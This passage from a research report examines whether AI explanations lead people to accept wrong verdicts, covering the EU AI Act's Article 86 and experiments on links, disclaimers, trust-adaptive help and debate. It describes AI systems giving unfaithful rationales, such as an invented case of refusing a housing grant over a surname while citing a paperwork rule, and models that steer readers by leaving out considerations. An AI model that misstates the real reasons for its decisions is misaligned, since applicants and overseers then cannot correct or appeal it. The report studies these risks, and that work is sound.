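The comparison with no label is more useful for policy because human-written text normally carries no label. It suggests that an AI label removes at most about a sixth of the message's effect. The comparison with a human expert allows for a larger difference. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who did not believe the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. Older people were also significantly less persuaded by a message with an AI label than by one with a human label.

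The researchers chose proposals because few people have firm opinions on them, so an argument about abortion or immigration would probably change fewer minds. They also did not include a group that read no message, and some people may have raised their rating because they guessed what the study was about. That would inflate the 9.74 points but should not affect the comparison between labels, because it would apply to every group.

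The experiment cannot show whether the arguments persuaded readers more than a simple endorsement would have, because nobody read only that an AI supported the proposal. It also did not test the effect of telling readers that GPT-4o argued for each proposal because the researchers told it to, which is the information that should matter most to a careful reader. A label that names an AI as the author does not reveal this. A label such as "An AI wrote this after someone told it to support the policy" might have had a different effect.

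### What a legal duty to explain can achieve

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes certain decisions about them using certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those used for visas, welfare benefits, jobs and credit. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

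Most of the Act's rules for such systems are not yet in force. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). It is less clear when people can first rely on Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems. But it depends on the same category of systems, so it may have little practical force before December 2027.

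A rationale that hides the real cause of a refusal would misstate the main elements of the decision, so it should not satisfy Article 86. But nobody could tell from the letter that the real cause was hidden. The Dutch experiments suggest that almost any explanation makes applicants more trusting and compliant. An agency that judges its explanations by satisfaction surveys, or by how few people appeal, could therefore conclude that unfaithful rationales work well. Legal training is not a reliable safeguard, since the law students in the bail experiment mostly trusted a biased model when its explanation left out race and gender.

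Regulators could instead test explanations against the system's decisions by changing one detail of an application at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Such tests can miss a cause that nobody thinks to vary, but they provide evidence that reading the letters cannot.

The AI's role in a decision can also be hard to explain, because the official who made the decision may not know what that role was. The specialists studied by Herdağdelen and colleagues rarely mentioned their AI agent, even though it had influenced most of their choices. An agency that relied on its officials' memories would probably understate the AI's contribution. The explanation would be better based on a record of what the system recommended and whether the official saw the recommendation before forming a view.

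The results from MIT Solve also suggest that reasons useful to an applicant could be harmful if the official reads them before deciding. Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person affected, so an agency could show its officials the AI's recommendation without its reasons and leave them to examine the file. But someone would still have to write the explanation, and if the AI wrote it after the official had decided, it might have little to do with the official's reasons. To avoid this, the official would have to write down those reasons when making the decision, which takes time that the agency may have bought the system to save.

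## Ways of presenting reasons that reduce unwarranted acceptance

Showing an official only the AI's recommendation keeps a persuasive rationale from misleading them. Researchers have tested other remedies, including links to sources, warnings, forced pauses and arguments against the AI's answer. A remedy has to make people reject wrong verdicts without rejecting as many right ones, because anyone can avoid overreliance by ignoring the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sorts remedies into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Nearly all the tests have used questions whose answers can be checked.

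### Links to sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. Nobody learned which answers were correct.

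| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination started below zero, meaning people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points, but adding an explanation to the links reversed most of that drop.

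With links, people took about 11 seconds longer when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. This may simply be because more careful people were more likely to click. Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer 63 percent of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

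Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Most people still agreed with Theta, although simple arithmetic was enough to spot the contradiction. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 percent with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may also have differed in other ways.

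More detailed sourcing can lower people's trust in an AI without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but their reliance on the AI's answers did not change significantly.

### Answering before seeing the AI's verdict

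People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's verdict can compare the two, which seemed to help the physicians Xu and colleagues studied. But answering first does not reliably protect people from an AI that gives bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently right model 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the consistently right one.

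Two of the four experiments measured trust using the question each person had been least sure about, which probably made people easier to persuade. But the difference between the groups with and without feedback is large. People started out trusting the model and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of its mistakes, which someone asking for moral advice may never get.

Asking people questions about the AI's answer may help where asking them for an initial guess does not. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an answer.

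### Warnings and training

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to GPT-4o's advice. The first added a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The second highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The third kept the reasoning but removed the stated answer, so readers had to work out which answer the reasoning supported. About 100 people saw each version, and another 100 saw the ordinary advice with its explanation.

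Everyone answered two law-school admission questions before seeing the advice and again afterward. Among people whose first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the results were:

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
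| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted, and it added almost no time. But this result depends on two questions, and it was only just significant in a study that made many comparisons. On a second task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, none of the three changes significantly improved the ratio.

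In a randomised trial on clinical decisions, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about disclaimers. A warning may also lose its effect with repetition. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people start to treat a repeated warning as background text, and may even take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest. People in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw the disclaimer only four times, so they had little chance to get used to it.

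AI errors can still mislead people who have had longer training. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those with error-free suggestions. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

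### Withholding the reasons or the verdict

Removing the rationale adds no reading time and sometimes loses little. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading AI explanations made them less accurate, while correct explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than no explanation. The MIT Solve evaluators likewise showed no clear benefit from seeing reasons as well as the recommendation.

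On moral questions, withholding reasons would probably do less, since the bare advice tested by Krügel and colleagues was already so influential.

The alternative is to give the reasons without the verdict. On the law-school questions, withholding the verdict reduced switching to wrong advice by 19 points and switching to right advice by 8, though the second change was not significant. The drawbacks were greater on the jar task, where GPT-4o set out a calculation but left people to finish it. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 percent, but the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91 to 67 percent. People also took much longer to work through the advice, and some evidently ignored it instead of finishing the calculation.

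### Help that depends on the person's trust

A warning may not help someone who already distrusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore adjusted the AI's assistance to how much each person trusted the AI. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence level, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct one.

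The system did not estimate trust. After each problem, people rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and the rating determined what they saw next:

- At 4 or below, the AI's next answer came with a short explanation supporting it.
- At 9 or 10, it came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong.
- In between, it came with no explanation.

Without this help, doctors with high trust accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when their trust was not low.

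Srinivasan and Thomason measured success by adding the rate of accepting wrong answers to the rate of rejecting right ones, using only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI. This total is one minus discrimination:

$$\text{Inappropriate reliance} = A_W + (1 - A_R) = 1 - D$$

Supporting explanations at moments of low trust reduced the total by 9 to 38 percent, depending on the task, and reasons against the AI's answer at moments of high trust reduced it by 19 to 36 percent. The improvement across all disagreements was smaller, because most people's trust was sometimes neither high nor low. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people.

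Timing seemed to matter, since the doctors were less accurate when supporting explanations appeared with every answer than when there were no explanations. However, people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the explanation's benefit may have come from the wait. A pause can help on its own. People with high trust accepted fewer wrong answers when they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

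A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Inappropriate reliance fell from 83.5 to 68.2 percent when trust was low or high.

The researchers also tried five ways of inferring trust from the course of the interaction, such as from how often the AI had recently been right. None worked well. On a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, none exceeded 0.5 at detecting either high or low trust. For now, a system would have to keep interrupting people to ask how much they trust it.

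Adapting explanations to users' trust would be risky for moral advice. The study's participants learned whether each answer was correct, so their trust had some basis in the AI's performance, and the researchers could check whether a supporting explanation corrected a mistaken doubt. Nobody can check this on a contested moral question. A chatbot that gave extra reasons only to sceptical users would then be a tool for persuading them, including those with good grounds for doubt.

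### Arguments against the verdict

Counter-arguments are easier to apply to moral verdicts, because someone can argue against a verdict without knowing whether it is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is the closest test on public policy. In it, people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI adviser or two AIs arguing opposite sides. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, a single adviser turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 22.9 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent for a debate. Similarly, in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers.

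Both experiments had an answer key, so it was possible to tell whether the arguments improved people's judgments. On moral questions, a counter-argument may change people's judgments without improving them. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of participants completely reversed their judgment of a trolley problem after a language model argued against it. If an AI recommends keeping a promise and then gives a strong argument for breaking it, some readers may defer to the argument they read last. Presenting both sides at similar length, in random order and without a verdict might reduce this risk, but that is an inference from these results, and nobody has shown that it works for moral advice.

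### What a source can show about a moral verdict

Researchers have tested links on factual questions, so the value of links for moral and policy advice is also an inference. Readers could follow a link and find that the AI has misdescribed a principle. If a chatbot advises pushing the stranger off the bridge and cites the principle of double effect, a reader who opens a linked encyclopedia entry may learn that the principle usually forbids it. A family refused a housing grant could use a link to check whether the rule in the letter exists and applies to them.

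Citing a source for a principle or rule doesn't show that the principle or rule produced the verdict. Suppose an AI system refused a family a grant because of their surname, then sent a letter linking to a real rule about missing paperwork. The link would work and the letter would describe the rule accurately, but the rationale would still be unfaithful because the paperwork wasn't the reason for the refusal. Accurate sources could even make such a rationale more convincing.

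### Comparing verdicts on near-identical cases

Showing readers the AI's verdicts on near-identical cases is the only remedy in this section that can reveal that a rationale is unfaithful. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains that staying late seems generous. Someone then adds the word "secretly" and asks again. If the verdict changes, a faithful rationale should mention the secrecy, but if it stays the same, a rationale that cites the secrecy as the deciding factor is suspect.

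This comparison needs no agreement about whether secrecy matters morally. It only checks whether something that changed the verdict appears in the stated reasons. The paper uses it to train models, but an AI system could also show the results to users. For the housing grant, an official might see something like this invented example:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs | Usual reason |
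|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | Income records are incomplete |
| One comma removed | 16 | Income records are incomplete |
| Different surname | 6 | Income records are sufficient |

The repeated runs show how much the verdict varies by chance. The version with the missing comma tests whether a trivial edit changes the verdict, which Herrewijnen and colleagues warn can happen. In this example, neither chance nor sensitivity to trivial edits explains the drop from 17 refusals to 6. Random inconsistency is probably not the main cause of misleading rationales in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), whose comparisons included pairs of scenarios that differed only in the people involved, found that most unfaithfulness remained even where the model's behaviour was consistent.

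No experiment has shown that such a display would stop people from accepting bad moral or policy verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from small studies. Only one of the six law students who could explore Lakkaraju and Bastani's biased bail model trusted it. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), people saw ten answers to the same prompt, and some thought that agreement among the answers suggested they were accurate. One participant said that frequent disagreement would lower their trust.

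That reaction to agreement can harm as well as help. If an official ran the original grant application ten times, the system would refuse it nearly every time, and the biased verdict would look reliable. The bias shows only when someone changes the surname. Even then, an average bias as small as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions could leave most individual verdicts unchanged, so an official who saw no difference in one case might wrongly conclude that the system was unbiased.

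Near-identical cases could also provide the feedback that moral advice otherwise lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped people predict its answers to altered versions of a question, although the benefit varied with how the researchers altered it. A reader of moral advice could use the AI's rationale to predict its verdict on a slightly different case, then check the actual verdict. Repeated wrong predictions would show that the AI's stated reasons were a poor guide to its decisions, though not that its moral view was mistaken. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues became more cautious when they saw an AI's errors, and they might respond to failed predictions in the same way, but this is untested.

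### Treating rationales as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people should treat a model's rationale as an argument to assess, rather than as an account of how the model reached its decision. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. On questions that call for deliberation, different models could be used to present arguments for different views. This is an opinion paper with no experiment, and they recommend testing whether such explanations improve people's decisions.

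The proposal seems to conflict with its own condition that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Ben did not need the chatbot's reasons about the laptop to be faithful, because he weighed them for himself.

The condition makes more sense when people use the rationale to decide how to deal with the system. A loan applicant who pays off her debts before reapplying needs the stated reason for her rejection to be faithful, and so does an official who uses the model's stated reasons to decide which of its other verdicts to trust. The condition therefore seems right for explanations that people use to predict, correct or appeal an AI's decisions, but too strict for arguments they can check for themselves.

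Removing the verdict would avoid part of the problem, because there would be no stated decision for the rationale to misreport. But like the coding agent studied by Herdağdelen and colleagues, a model that only lists considerations could still steer people, by leaving some out or making one side sound stronger. A reader could test for this by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the options, and checking whether the balance of the arguments changes too.
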